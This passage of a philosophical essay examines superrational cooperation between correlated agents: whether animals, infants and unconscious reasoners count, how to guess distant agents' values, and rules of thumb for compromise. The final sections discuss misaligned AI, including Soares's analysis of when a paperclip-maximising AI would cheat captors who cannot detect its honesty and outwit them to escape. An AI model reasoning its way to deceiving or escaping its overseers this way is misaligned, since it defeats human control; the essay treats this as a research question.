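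His proposal reduces the dependence on correlation in one respect. A norm's requirements would no longer vary with how closely two particular agents resemble each other, so a norm of honesty could cover Alice. But an agent who cares only about her own goals still needs a reason to comply when breaking the norm would serve those goals better, and that reason again depends on how many others would comply if she did. Wide agreement also doesn't guarantee that a norm protects those who had no part in the agreement. For example, the 20 sadists could agree to respect one another's boundaries while still ignoring those of the slaves.

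### What a defender can keep

A defender of Drescher's argument has to give up the claim that it derives an "ought" from facts alone, because it needs a goal to start from. She also has to give up the idea that its conclusions bind everyone, since an agent with no correlated partners, or whose goals nobody else can advance, may have no reason of this kind to help anyone. And she can't use the argument to criticise the goals themselves, because it works for cruel goals as well as kind ones.

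If an agent's choices are correlated strongly enough with other agents' choices, she has reason to help strangers who can neither repay her nor find out that she helped, and to do so in earnest, even if her goals are purely selfish. This conclusion would have surprised Gauthier. It partly answers the egoist who asks why she should be moral when nobody is looking, but only where her choice is good enough evidence about someone else's.

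For people who already care about others, it matters less that the reasons are strategic. The suffering-reducer builds her society of artists so that there will be less suffering elsewhere, which is a moral aim. Her concern for the art-lover's values is only a means, but it still serves that aim, just as a doctor's interest in raising money for her hospital serves her patients.

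## Animals, infants and other beings that follow no decision procedure

Some beings may have welfare but follow no decision procedure that would make their choices vary with a distant stranger's reasoning. A mouse can be in pain, for example, and a newborn can be hungry. We can call these beings non-agents, although a mouse does choose in a loose sense when it runs from a cat. If an agent's reasons to help others come from correlated choices, it is hard to see what reason she has to help a non-agent.

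### Why non-agents get no weight

Suppose a second letter gives each of the 20 players of the donation game the chance to pay $1 to save a different dog from a beating. The players reason exactly alike, and each cares only about her own bank balance. If they all pay, every dog is safe, but each player is $1 poorer than if they all refuse. EDT and FDT, like CDT, therefore recommend that each player refuse, even though the players' choices are perfectly correlated and the price is only $1.

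One reason is that a dog's behaviour doesn't vary with a player's choice, so the correlation between them is zero. By the rule for two agents, no benefit to the dog could then be large enough to justify helping it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a player in the donation circle has reason to help a successor who can do nothing for her. She gives because her predecessor reasons as she does, and her predecessor's gift comes to her. When she pays to protect a dog, she also gets evidence that the other players are paying, but all their money goes to dogs, which doesn't benefit her or anything she values.

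An agent therefore has a superrational reason to help beings of some kind only if correlated agents promote her own values when they help such beings. Non-agents cannot choose to help her in return, and she is not one of them. However much they suffer, they have no weight in the argument unless some agent already cares about them. Making the beatings ten times worse, for example, would not change the $1 that each player saves by refusing.

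Oesterheld accepts this, and concludes that superrationality and ordinary morality differ strongly on who is morally relevant. Drescher reportedly excludes beings that don't make choices by comparing alternatives and picking one for the sake of a goal. He thinks they lack the symmetry with the agent on which his argument depends. This raises an awkward question for him, because if a fish's pain doesn't count against an act, even a tiny gain would seem to justify torturing it.

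### Reasoners that feel nothing

The same argument can give weight to beings that can't suffer at all. Luca, who believes that consciousness can't arise from computation alone, has reason to promote the values of reasoners he considers unconscious. Oesterheld notes that neither working out conditional probabilities nor tracing causes and effects requires any feeling. (Oesterheld is sceptical of Luca's theory of consciousness, but the example needs only that Luca believes it.)

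If Luca instead cared about conscious experience only in humans, he would still have reason to spend a dollar on some pattern of crystals that the unconscious reasoners value. But he would have no such reason to spend it on a mouse he believes is in agony, unless other agents cared about mice. Whether a being counts depends on whether it reasons and has goals it can share in a compromise, not on what Luca believes it feels.

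Luca can promote the unconscious reasoners' values without thinking that the reasoners matter. He does so because agents who reason like him may then promote his values, just as someone might pay a company's bill without believing that the company has feelings. The example is therefore no problem for Oesterheld, who treats superrationality as a way of pursuing goals one already has. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base all of morality on superrationality, since the result sounds absurd as an account of who matters.

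Cooperators also have a practical reason not to make consciousness the test for whose values to promote. Agents across a large universe may hold many theories of consciousness, and some may think that nothing made of flesh can be conscious. If Luca ignores the values of reasoners he considers unconscious, he should expect others to do the same, and some of them may consider him unconscious.

### Help through the agents who care

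Non-agents can still benefit if agents care about them. A compromise utility function includes whatever the agents value, and some agents value the welfare of animals. Suppose ten agents have equal weights, and three of them give animals half of their concern. Animals then get 3/10 × 1/2 = 15% of the weight in the compromise, and all ten agents should give animals that weight when they act, including the seven who don't care about animals.

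Oesterheld's art-lover has reason to relieve suffering, including that of wild animals and the victims of blood sports. These animals would benefit even if nobody in their own world cared about them.

If animals have a weight of 15%, the share of resources they get depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Suppose we treat everything else the agents value as a single goal with a weight of 85%. If value grows with the logarithm of spending, the animals get 15%. If it grows with the square root, they get 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.85²), or about 3%. If returns don't diminish, the animals get everything when a dollar does more than 5.7 times as much good for them as for the other goal, and nothing when it does less.

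The animals' weight depends on how many agents care about them and how much. Doubling the number of animals leaves their weight at 15%, but adding an eleventh agent with no interest in animals lowers it to about 13.6%. If one of the other seven agents devotes half her concern to making animals suffer, their net weight falls to 10%. If the three sympathetic agents care only about mammals, a suffering octopus gets no weight.

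Even agents who care about animals may not want what is good for each animal. Someone who loves wilderness may want more predators, which is bad for the prey.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes a similar approach in *The Animals Issue* (1992). He bases morality on rules that rational agents would agree to, and denies that animals have any direct moral standing, but he allows that hurting an animal can wrong the people who care about it. This leaves animals unprotected when no one will ever know they were hurt. Carruthers imagines Astrid, who leaves Earth forever in a rocket with her cat and, out of boredom, uses the cat as a dartboard. He says she acts wrongly because she shows a cruel character.

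Superrationality gives a different answer about Astrid. The cat's pain counts against her act even in deep space, because distant agents who want less suffering want this whether or not they ever hear about the cat. But the pain counts only because these agents care about it, and only if Astrid's choices are correlated with those of agents who could advance her goals. Many people would say that the cat's own pain is the main reason to put down the darts.

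### Beings that share part of the procedure

One could also argue for including some non-agents because they are partly agents already or will become agents. Infants are the most promising example, since most grow into adults who deliberate, and some of those adults may make decisions that correlate with those of the people who looked after them. An agent who wants to help such an adult has good reason to make sure she is fed, taught and kept healthy as a child.

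This resembles the donation ladder, because each generation looks after the next and nobody can repay her own carers. As in the ladder with known positions, the reasoning works best for updateless agents. An adult knows that someone kept her alive as a baby, so an EDT agent who takes this as given can't treat her own care for a child as evidence that she was cared for. An updateless agent can ask which policy she would have chosen before she knew she had survived.

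How many infants this protects depends on what the carers know. Suppose care costs $2 and is worth $5 to the adult an infant becomes, and that a share *p* of infants grow up to be reasoners. Caring for all of them costs 2/*p* dollars for each one who becomes a reasoner. With perfect correlation, this is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.4. But if a doctor can tell at birth that a child will never reason, the carers would do better to leave that child out. They would also have no reason of this kind to relieve pain that leaves no trace in the adult. Most people would think the pain matters now in both cases.

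Future selves are easier to include because a person's later self usually reasons much as she does now. But if dementia will take away that ability, her later self will make no choices that correlate with hers. She may still want her later self to be comfortable, and other agents can take that wish into account. Her later self is then helped indirectly, through an agent who cares about her, even though the two are the same person at different times.

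Clever animals raise the question of what it takes to follow a decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* describes a dispute between philosophers who think morality and moral agency set humans apart and others who see more continuity with animals. It says the dispute has turned out to be as much about concepts as about evidence. Some philosophers go further and argue anything sentient acts on motivating reasons, which would make even a mouse a simple kind of agent.

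For a mouse's values to count, the mouse would have to be an agent whose choices vary with the decider's. By the rule about reasons, if a person gives because her choice is evidence about other reasoners, it tells her nothing about what a chimpanzee will do, since a chimpanzee has never considered that argument. If she comforts a stranger out of sympathy, and chimpanzees feel something similar, her choices and theirs might be weakly correlated. If that correlation were 0.01 and she and a chimpanzee could help only each other, she should help it if it would gain more than 100 times what she would lose. This would give some animals protection, but they would be the ones whose decisions most resemble hers, which may not be the ones that suffer most.

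EDT is more inclusive here than FDT because it counts correlations that come from two brains' common ancestry, whereas FDT requires some shared function. A human and a chimpanzee may both compute something like "go towards food", but the output of that small routine doesn't determine whether either of them helps a stranger.

### Choosing as if one might have been anyone

Harsanyi's impartial chooser has an equal chance of being each person her choice affects. Someone who wants to include animals could also give her a chance of being a mouse.

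Whether a chooser accepts a rule can depend on which beings she thinks she might turn out to be. Suppose ten agents and 90 mice live together, and a rule would lower each agent's welfare by 5 units and raise each mouse's by 1. A chooser who is certain to be one of the agents expects to lose 5 units, so she rejects it. A chooser with an equal chance of being any of the 100 expects to gain (90 × 1 − 10 × 5)/100 = 0.4 units, so she accepts it.

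In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their wealth, their talents and their idea of a good life. Mark Rowlands argues that the veil should also hide whether they are rational, because nobody earns that either. Peter Carruthers replies that this would make Rawls's theory incoherent, because the theory treats morality as rules that rational agents make for dealing with one another.

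Part of this reply is hasty. The chooser must be able to reason while she chooses, but she can choose on behalf of a being that can't reason. People do this when they write instructions for their own care in late dementia. So a deciding agent can set aside, at least in imagination, the knowledge that she will be one of the deciders, though it is less clear why she should.

Updatelessness gives an agent no additional reason to promote a mouse's values, even though it has her ignore what she has learned about her own position. In FDT's formula, she sets aside an observation, which is one of the inputs to her decision function. Nothing in a mouse runs that function, so her policy specifies no action for the case where she finds that she is a mouse. The policy does affect mice, because it determines how agents treat them, but the value of those effects to her depends on *V*, which updatelessness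 leaves unchanged. A selfish agent pays Omega $100 because she is the one who would have won $10,000 on heads, but she would not have been the mouse on either side of the coin.

Updatelessness can protect people who lose the ability to reason. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of a brain injury that destroys this ability. Looking after the injured would leave each healthy person 1 unit worse off and each injured person 500 units better off. Before people know whether they will be injured, the policy's expected value to each of them is 0.01 × 500 − 0.99 × 1 = 4.01 units. Updateless agents would keep to the policy even after learning that they were healthy, although the injured could no longer choose to reciprocate.

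This is harder to extend to people born without the ability. A healthy woman might say that she could have been born with the same condition, but no earlier version of her faced that risk and made a choice about it. Whether an updateless agent should count such possibilities depends on how much of its knowledge it should set aside, which is unsettled.

The chooser who might be anyone also needs a way to compare a mouse's welfare with her own. Comparing two agents is already difficult, but a utility function at least represents how an agent ranks uncertain prospects. A mouse may have no such ranking, so someone has to decide on its behalf how bad a day of hunger is compared with a broken leg. Insects also far outnumber people, so if insects are sentient, a chooser with an equal chance of being any sentient creature would almost certainly be an insect. A person who accepts all this because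 it seems fair already believes that these creatures' welfare matters.

### Rules that might exclude their author

Oesterheld's warning about narrow rules suggests another defence of animals. A defender of Drescher could argue that a person who would kill weaker beings for her own benefit should expect stronger beings to kill her for theirs, to the extent that their relation to her is like her relation to the weaker beings.

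Whether an agent risks being excluded by stronger agents depends on why she excludes weaker beings. If her rule is to ignore anyone much less capable than herself, agents much more capable than she is may ignore her by the same rule. Oesterheld's rule excludes only beings that don't cooperate superrationally, so it doesn't create this risk for her. A mouse can't apply either rule, so it can't respond to its exclusion by excluding her.

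She might reply that she can't be sure how much deliberation stronger agents require of a being before they treat it well. A mind that follows arguments a billion steps long might see human deliberation as a reflex. Suppose she has a 1% chance of meeting such a mind, surviving the encounter is worth 10,000 units to her, and treating animals well costs 1 unit. By the rule for two agents, she should treat animals well if the strength of correlation between her policy and the mind's is above 1/(0.01 × 10,000), or 0.01.

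That is a low threshold, but her choice may not meet it. Her policy towards mice is evidence about the mind's policy towards humans only if both decide for the same reason. If she is kind to mice because she fears someone stronger, the mind shares her reason only if it fears something stronger still. She would also stop protecting the mice if she became confident that nobody stronger existed. Even while she feared someone stronger, she might favour a clever program with no feelings over a mouse, because the program's relation to her would be more like her own relation to the superior mind.

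The same gap appears in a proposal by Paul Almond, which Oesterheld quotes. Almond suggests that a civilisation could create many simulations whose inhabitants live well, to make it more likely that the civilisation itself lives in such a simulation. If its members want good treatment only for themselves, they could be kind to the simulated reasoners and indifferent to the simulated mice. They should then expect a simulator who thinks as they do to treat them well and their mice badly, which they wouldn't mind.

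### The same dispute in contract theories

Contract theorists of morality have had to deal with these beings for much longer. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepts the harsh conclusion that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside any morality based on mutual benefit. He observes that humans gain from their dealings with horses but do not cooperate with them.

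Few people would accept excluding babies, even if some would accept excluding horses. The philosophers Bauer and Svolba describe this difficulty, usually called the challenge of marginal cases. People often justify treating animals differently by pointing to human rationality. But many humans, including infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, are no more rational than animals. Anyone who excludes animals for lacking rationality must therefore also exclude these humans, find another reason to include them, or stop using rationality as the test.

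Rawls includes infants because they normally develop the capacity that matters to him. He admits that people who permanently lack it present a difficulty. He thinks that cruelty to animals is wrong and that people owe them compassion. He avoids Gauthier's conclusion by placing those duties outside his theory of justice, and he doubts that a contract theory can naturally include them.

Carruthers tries to extend protection to all humans but no animals. He argues that there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, or between a severely disabled person and one who is merely slow, so a rule that excluded some humans would invite abuse. He adds that hardly anyone could live with a rule that denied protection to their own children or ageing parents.

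These may be good reasons for people who share a society, but they do very little to support the superrational case. Correlation comes in degrees, so an agent can give less weight as correlation weakens, without drawing a sharp line. People's love for their own families counts in a compromise, but again only because agents care about their families.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) bases right and wrong on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon includes infants because infancy is a stage in the life of a being who will be able to assess reasons. He also thinks being born to humans is a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans. These facts about infants do not make their choices vary with a stranger's.

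Scanlon considers whether a trustee could object to principles on behalf of animals. Such a trustee could solve one problem in a compromise by deciding how to represent a mouse's welfare as a utility function. But if she is only imaginary, nobody's help depends on whether the others listen to her. If she is a real agent whose choices are correlated with theirs, her values count like anyone else's, and the mouse gets whatever weight she gives it. A large universe probably contains many such agents, but the weight they bring still depends on the number of trustees, not the number of mice.

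The table compares who counts directly under Gauthier's theory, under superrational cooperation and on a view that counts all welfare.

| Being | Gauthier | Superrational cooperation | All welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy neighbour whose choices are uncorrelated with the agent's | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distant correlated reasoner who can't repay the agent | No | Yes | Yes, if sentient |
| Correlated reasoner that feels nothing | Only if both sides can gain from dealing with each other | Yes | No |
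| Infant who will grow up to reason | Not yet | Only for the sake of the later adult | Yes |
| Mouse | No | No | Yes |

Superrationality reaches further than Gauthier's theory in one direction and less far in another, but neither gives the mouse any weight of its own.

### Where the concern has to come from

None of these four routes gives an agent a reason to help a being simply because it suffers. Any such reason comes from her own final values. Oesterheld, for example, describes his values as mostly about the welfare of sentient beings, with a strong priority for preventing their suffering, so his concern for animals doesn't depend on a theory of correlated choices.

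Christine Korsgaard's *Interacting with Animals* offers a reason someone might hold such values. She argues that things can be good or bad for an animal from its own point of view, as they can for a person. She thinks that good and bad in the morally significant sense exist only because there are such beings. On this view, a mouse's pain matters whether or not the mouse can reason about anyone's choices. Korsgaard reaches this view from within the Kantian tradition, which has usually given rationality a special place.

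The claim also fits a distinction that Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* takes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Quinn separates a morality of respect for the authority of rational agents to run their own lives from a morality of humanity, which is concern for the welfare of others, human or not. The two overlap but depend on different features of a being. Superrationality then does not have to explain kindness to mice, which is also true under Ngo's distinction between care and respect.

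An agent who already cares about animals can still use the argument to help them, though not always the ones near her. The suffering-reducer who builds a society of artists leaves some suffering in her own world so that art-lovers will relieve more elsewhere. This exchange is good if only total welfare counts. But relief in another galaxy does nothing for an animal she leaves in pain, and a person who thinks she owes something to each animal in her care may refuse the exchange.

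If concern for non-agents rests on final values, superrationality can't show an indifferent agent that she should care about them. It can give her a reason to act as if she cared, if enough agents correlated with her do care and have something to offer. If none of them care, she can let a mouse suffer to save a dollar without violating EDT or FDT. Anyone who thinks she is acting wrongly needs a premise about suffering itself, which neither theory contains.

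## How to act when the other agents' values are poorly known

What the correlated agents want determines how much a mouse or a society of artists counts in a compromise. In the examples so far, the deciding agent knew what they wanted. But someone who hopes to cooperate with distant civilisations will never hear from them, so she has to guess their values from what she can observe on one planet.

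An agent's guesses about others' values can be rough and still be useful, but mistakes make cooperation less attractive. Suppose each cooperator has a probability *p* of understanding the values it tries to promote, and that help based on a misunderstanding is worth nothing. Help that would have been worth *v* is worth only *pv* on average. Suppose also that an agent who understood the others' values would help whenever her resources did more than six times as much good for those values as for her own. If *p* is 0.5, she should help only when they would do more than 12 times as much.

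### Where an agent can look for evidence

Oesterheld suggests estimating other agents' values using evolutionary psychology, which studies how natural selection shaped people's attitudes, including their moral ones. If caring for children and resenting cheats helped our ancestors survive, similar pressures may have produced similar attitudes on other planets. But a species that lays a million eggs and abandons them may not care much about its young. Even where evolution explains how a species treats its neighbours, we can infer little from it about what that species wants for galaxies it will never visit. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* offers only very basic guesses about aliens, such as that they probably prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbours to quarrelsome ones.

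Cultural history shows how much values can vary within one species. Oesterheld observes that human values cluster around religions, nations and political camps. Many people hold most of the moral views in the Quran or most of those in the Bible, but far fewer hold a mixture. He thinks these clusters are partly accidental. If history had gone slightly differently, the Bible might have required fasting during Ramadan, and in a large enough universe there are planets where it does. The gaps between human cultures may therefore not exist across the universe as a whole. Human cultures also share one biology and have long influenced one another, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred separate planets would.

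An agent can also look at what people want today, especially people who accept the argument for cooperating. Lukas Gloor, in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, argues that values found on Earth are enough to start with, because our world, like a television channel picked at random, probably resembles some others. He would perhaps give more weight to values whose holders are receptive to superrationality. Finnveden adds that human values are unusually easy to promote, because an agent can support the people who hold them and ask for their advice.

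This is probably the best evidence available, but it is still poor. The agent needs to know how common each value is across worlds, and her own world may resemble some others without resembling most of them. The people who accept the argument are also few, and many of them heard about it through the same small research community. If 20 out of 30 of them want above all to reduce suffering, that may only reflect what kind of people read essays on the subject. And if DiGiovanni is right that an agent's choices correlate mainly with those of like-minded agents, even a perfect survey of cooperators would not show what her own partners value.

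Finally, an agent can ask what others would want if they thought carefully and knew more. Suppose a civilisation builds temples only because it believes they prevent earthquakes. It would gain nothing from temples on other planets, but it might well want fewer earthquakes there. Reflection can correct mistakes like this, but its results are hard to predict. Two people may start with the same values and reach different conclusions, and an agent can easily persuade itself that everyone would end up agreeing with it.

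### How exact the guess has to be

Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, meaning that a future missing one small part of them could be almost worthless to us. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but never gets bored, so it might spend eternity replaying a single excellent experience. If alien values are just as fragile, an outsider who tries to promote them will probably fail.

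Oesterheld agrees that human values are complex, but thinks an incomplete picture of them is still useful. Endless repeated happiness may be dull, but he considers it much better than a world full of suffering. He grants that this judgment may reflect his own values. Yudkowsky was also discussing a harder problem, how to give an AI the values of one particular species. A cooperator only has to benefit many correlated agents, and it doesn't matter which ones.

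How useful an imprecise guess about other agents' values is depends on how those values are distributed. If they form tiny clusters with nothing in between, a guess that narrowly misses a cluster benefits nobody. If they fill a continuous region, the same guess benefits agents whose values differ slightly from the ones the agent had in mind. Oesterheld sketches both possibilities but has no data to choose between them.

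Some values may also be easier to guess than others. Many people think a good future requires many specifically human things, but that suffering is bad whatever the details. If so, more aliens may share our dislike of suffering than our idea of a good life. Finnveden gives an example in which ten times as many agents share a person's view of suffering as share her idea of a good future, but their choices are on average half as strongly correlated with hers. This multiplies the value of work on reducing suffering by five, relative to work on her idea of a good future. He says he has thought about this less than anything else on his list.

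### Working rules

Oesterheld doubts that cooperators need a formal theory of compromise. People who have never studied game theory can divide things fairly, and nobody can write down even their own utility function precisely. He proposes several rules of thumb instead, many of which are also good advice for ordinary cooperation.

The mildest approach is to give up things that are only slightly useful to oneself but very valuable to others. Suppose a civilisation could use a moon for storage, but the moon has the only forest for light years around. If many distant agents love wilderness, the civilisation should store its goods elsewhere. This rule works even when estimates of others' values are far off. If the civilisation thinks the forest is worth 100 times as much to the others as the storage is to itself, it could be overestimating by a factor of ten and still have good reason to leave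 the moon alone.

Gloor's CLR essay emphasises comparative advantage more. An agent should look for the values she is unusually well placed to promote, and perhaps work only on those. Someone who wants to reduce suffering, but is a brilliant composer and a hopeless nurse, might do best to write music for agents who value art. By contrast, Oesterheld imagines civilisations of superb mathematicians who want new theorems and gain nothing from a proof they already have. Human mathematicians could hardly help them.

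Another rule is to stay out of contests in which the two sides' efforts cancel out. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that charities for and against gun control could each redirect some of their funds to something both sides want. Suppose 60 people give $100 each to one side and 50 give $100 each to the other. If both sides withdraw $5,000, the first is still $1,000 ahead, and $10,000 is available for, say, medicine.

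Distant agents have to rely on the correlation between their decisions because they can't sign an agreement, as donors on Earth can. Finnveden describes a supporter of faction A who stops fighting faction B and works on something both factions value. Faction A loses a little influence on her planet. But on planets where the positions are reversed, supporters of B may reason the same way, which would give A more influence there.

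She also has to consider A's other supporters, who may stop fighting too. Suppose the two factions are equally large, and that her choice raises the chance of leaving the contest by *a* among supporters of A and by *b* among supporters of B. Count the influence that each person contributes as 1, and let *g* be what that person's work on the shared goal would be worth to A. When a supporter of A leaves, A gains *g* − 1, and when a supporter of B leaves, A gains *g* + 1. With many people on each side, she should leave when *a*(*g* − 1) + *b*(*g* + 1) is positive, or

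*g* > (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)

If the correlations *a* and *b* are equal, any shared benefit is enough reason for her to stop fighting. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1, she should keep fighting unless the shared goal is worth at least 71% as much to her side as the contest.

An agent who knows little about the others' values can also favour outcomes that are good under many value systems. Preventing a war that would ruin a planet is useful to art-lovers, suffering-reducers and most others, so she doesn't need to know how common each group is. Saving her grandmother's dialect is useful to far fewer. But a minority may care so much about something that their stake in it outweighs a mild benefit to everybody, so Oesterheld also tells agents to consider who has the most at stake.

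His last rule is a check for bias. Before acting, an agent should ask whether cooperators with other values would plausibly make the same decision. Suppose the suffering-reducer wants to give her cause double weight because it is urgent. An art-lover could claim double weight for art because it is profound, so the decision fails the test. A decision to spend money wherever it does the most good by anyone's values would pass. The test can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as a false belief about what most aliens want.

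### What the rules recommend in practice

These rules give people less reason to campaign for their own values. Finnveden thinks someone determined to spread one moral theory, such as the view that only pleasure and pain matter, should become somewhat more welcoming to others. He doesn't expect this to change much, because the contests that seem most important for the future, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, are not mainly about what should happen across the universe.

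Finnveden sees more scope for cooperation between two groups who do disagree about that. Both care about the very long-term future, but one mainly wants to bring about good things, while the other mainly wants to prevent terrible ones, usually suffering. Some people in each group already take the argument for cooperation seriously. He advises the groups to help each other when this takes little away from their own goals, to choose their work a little more by skill and a little less by values, and to avoid doing each other serious harm. He guesses that his choices give at least 10% as much evidence about what people with different values will do as about what people who share his values will do. On that estimate, an opportunity to help the other group is worth taking if that group gains more than ten times what his own group loses.

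Oesterheld and Finnveden also favour moral reflection and a society that can cooperate. Later generations will probably know more about which values exist, and they may have to decide what to do with whole galaxies. A person who can't identify the right compromise today can still make it more likely that someone will later.

The table gives Finnveden's rough estimates of how some priorities would change.

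| Possible priority | Effect of cooperating with distant agents |
|---|---|
| Helping humans with different universe-wide values | Those values get at least 10% as much weight as one's own |
| Making AI more likely to benefit alien civilisations | 1.5 to 10 times as valuable |
| Preventing human extinction from causes other than AI | Slightly less valuable, but probably not less than half as valuable |
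| Preventing a takeover by AI with the wrong values | Slightly less valuable, but probably not less than half as valuable |

The entry on extinction shows how speculative these figures are. If humans die out, aliens may settle some of the space humans would have used, and a cooperator gives some weight to what the aliens want. Finnveden estimates that aliens would never reach about a third of that space, and that intelligent life would have a one-third chance of not evolving on Earth again. Multiplying these leaves about a tenth of the space empty on average. So even if alien values counted as much as human ones, preventing extinction would keep about a tenth of its value. He would be surprised if alien values deserved more than half as much weight as human ones, so he expects a much smaller reduction in the value of preventing extinction.

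### Whether AI systems are among the correlated agents

The last row of the table concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose values are very different from those its makers intended. Many distant civilisations may have built such systems. If human choices are correlated with the choices of these systems, a cooperator has some reason to promote the systems' values too.

Finnveden is unsure whether humans can cooperate with AI systems on the basis of a shared decision procedure. A shared reason for cooperating could link the two despite their different values, but AI systems probably differ from humans more than evolved aliens do, both in how they think and in the choices they face. Many AI systems may also have no interest in distant places, or reject this kind of cooperation.

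Differences in knowledge could weaken the link further. Chi and Aldred point out that a superintelligent AI might already know what humans have chosen. Like the player who has heard the postal clerk's tip, it could then no longer treat its own choice as evidence about theirs, unless it was updateless.

If the correlation does exist, one response is to build AI so that it at least has habits and values that distant AI systems would approve of if it turns out misaligned. Finnveden finds it very hard to tell which changes would help and which would do harm. Making AI more willing to seek bargains that benefit everyone looks safer, since evolved aliens would probably welcome that too.

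### Whether such an AI would be kind to humans

Nate Soares, who helped develop FDT, thinks people misunderstand the theory when they hope that a powerful AI following it would spare humanity out of a general spirit of cooperation. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor's choice depends on the agent's. If the predictor has filled both boxes regardless, the agent takes both. Similarly, it defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock labelled "cooperate", because the rock does the same thing whatever the agent does.

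Soares fears that humans would be much like the rock. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, and humans will release it if they think it will give them half the universe in return. Let *p*₁ be the chance that they release it if it would keep the bargain and *p*₀ the chance that they release it if it wouldn't. Keeping the bargain brings it an expected *p*₁/2 of the universe and cheating brings it *p*₀, so it should keep the bargain only if *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀. If humans can't tell honest systems from dishonest ones, *p*₁ equals *p*₀, and it cheats. Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to tell whether it was honest could probably build a kind AI instead. He also thinks a real superintelligence would outwit its captors.

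Several readers, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replied that half the universe is the wrong amount to consider. Greenblatt thinks an AI is fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want, though it might still kill a great many of them in a conflict or in its haste. The inequality helps explain why the amount matters, because an AI asked for a millionth of the universe has reason to hand it over if honesty raises its chance of release by even slightly more than a millionth in relative terms. Soares answers that an AI could still make a lot of paperclips from a star system, and that a superintelligence could become almost certain that the humans had been unable to tell whether it was honest.

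Humans in other branches of the world could also provide the compensation. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits, and in some branches humans may build an AI that shares their values. They could then make some paperclips in exchange for AIs sparing humans in the branches where humans failed. Soares doubts that they could offer much. If success depended on a long series of unlikely quantum events, the successful branches would be extremely rare, and the survivors would also have to satisfy AIs that wanted many things besides paperclips. Others think that humans would have nearly everything they wanted after using a small part of the universe, so they could be generous with the rest.

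Cooperation between distant agents can avoid part of Soares's objection because, as in the donation circle, players don't need to be able to reward whoever helps them. An AI might therefore spare humans who could never detect its honesty or reward it, if this made it more likely that agents elsewhere were promoting its values. But Finnveden notes that this works only if some distant agents want young civilisations to survive, and want it more than the other things the AI could do for them with the same resources. Soares accepts that kind aliens might trade with an AI for stored copies of human minds, which would also depend on someone already caring about humans.

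### Whether the effects are too uncertain to guide action

All these estimates may be too weak to act on. Someone who tries to help unknown agents across the universe may face what philosophers call cluelessness. Unlike a gambler, who knows the odds of a coin toss, they would have no sensible way to assign probabilities, or even to say whether an action is more likely to help than to harm.

Chi and Aldred reply that an agent doesn't solve the problem by ignoring distant agents. If her choices are correlated with theirs, a decision to improve the lives of farm animals also has unknown implications elsewhere, whether or not she thinks about the correlation. Gloor likewise warns in a CLR essay that ignoring the argument isn't necessarily the safe option.

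This shows that cluelessness is a problem for everyone who thinks such correlations might matter, but not what they should do about it. One commenter illustrated the difficulty with an action that has a 10% chance of mattering through correlations. If it does, its expected value lies between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹ units, and the agent can't narrow the range. If it doesn't, its expected value is 10²⁰. Overall, the expected value lies between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰. The 90% chance that correlations don't matter makes almost no difference, and the agent still can't say whether the action is good.

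The agent could act as if the universe were small, since that is the only case in which she would know how to evaluate her choices. Chi and Aldred are uncomfortable with this because the same policy would have her ignore every other possibility that made her choices hard to evaluate.

Chi and Aldred take more seriously the problem that agents with very different options may not recognise the same act as cooperation. According to some unpublished work, this makes the whole idea irrelevant. Chi and Aldred hope that agents can instead make the same general commitment to benefit everyone they are correlated with, and work out the details separately. One commenter agreed that a great deal depends on whether agents can do this, but was not convinced that they can.

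People who have worked on the idea still think it could matter a good deal, though their estimates are personal judgments rather than measurements. Oesterheld told Chi and Aldred that acting on it is roughly as valuable to him as multiplying the resources of agents with his values by 1.5 to 5. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that learning everything relevant about this kind of cooperation would be worth 5% to 10% as much as learning everything relevant about making AI share human values. He later said that some of the figures behind this guess seemed too low.

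For now, Chi and Aldred recommend taking actions that are likely to help a wide range of agents without setting back one's own values much, and leaving the details to people or AI systems that understand them better. A commenter suggested ensuring that future AI is good at philosophy and letting it solve decision theory before it makes any decision this important. Chi agreed with much of this and said she was not excited by the existing ideas for making AI cooperate in this way.

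If an agent waits, its successors may learn what distant agents value and so help them more effectively. But if the successors also learn what those agents have chosen, they lose their reason to cooperate unless they are updateless or have already committed to cooperating. Finnveden therefore suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these questions until they and their makers are more competent.
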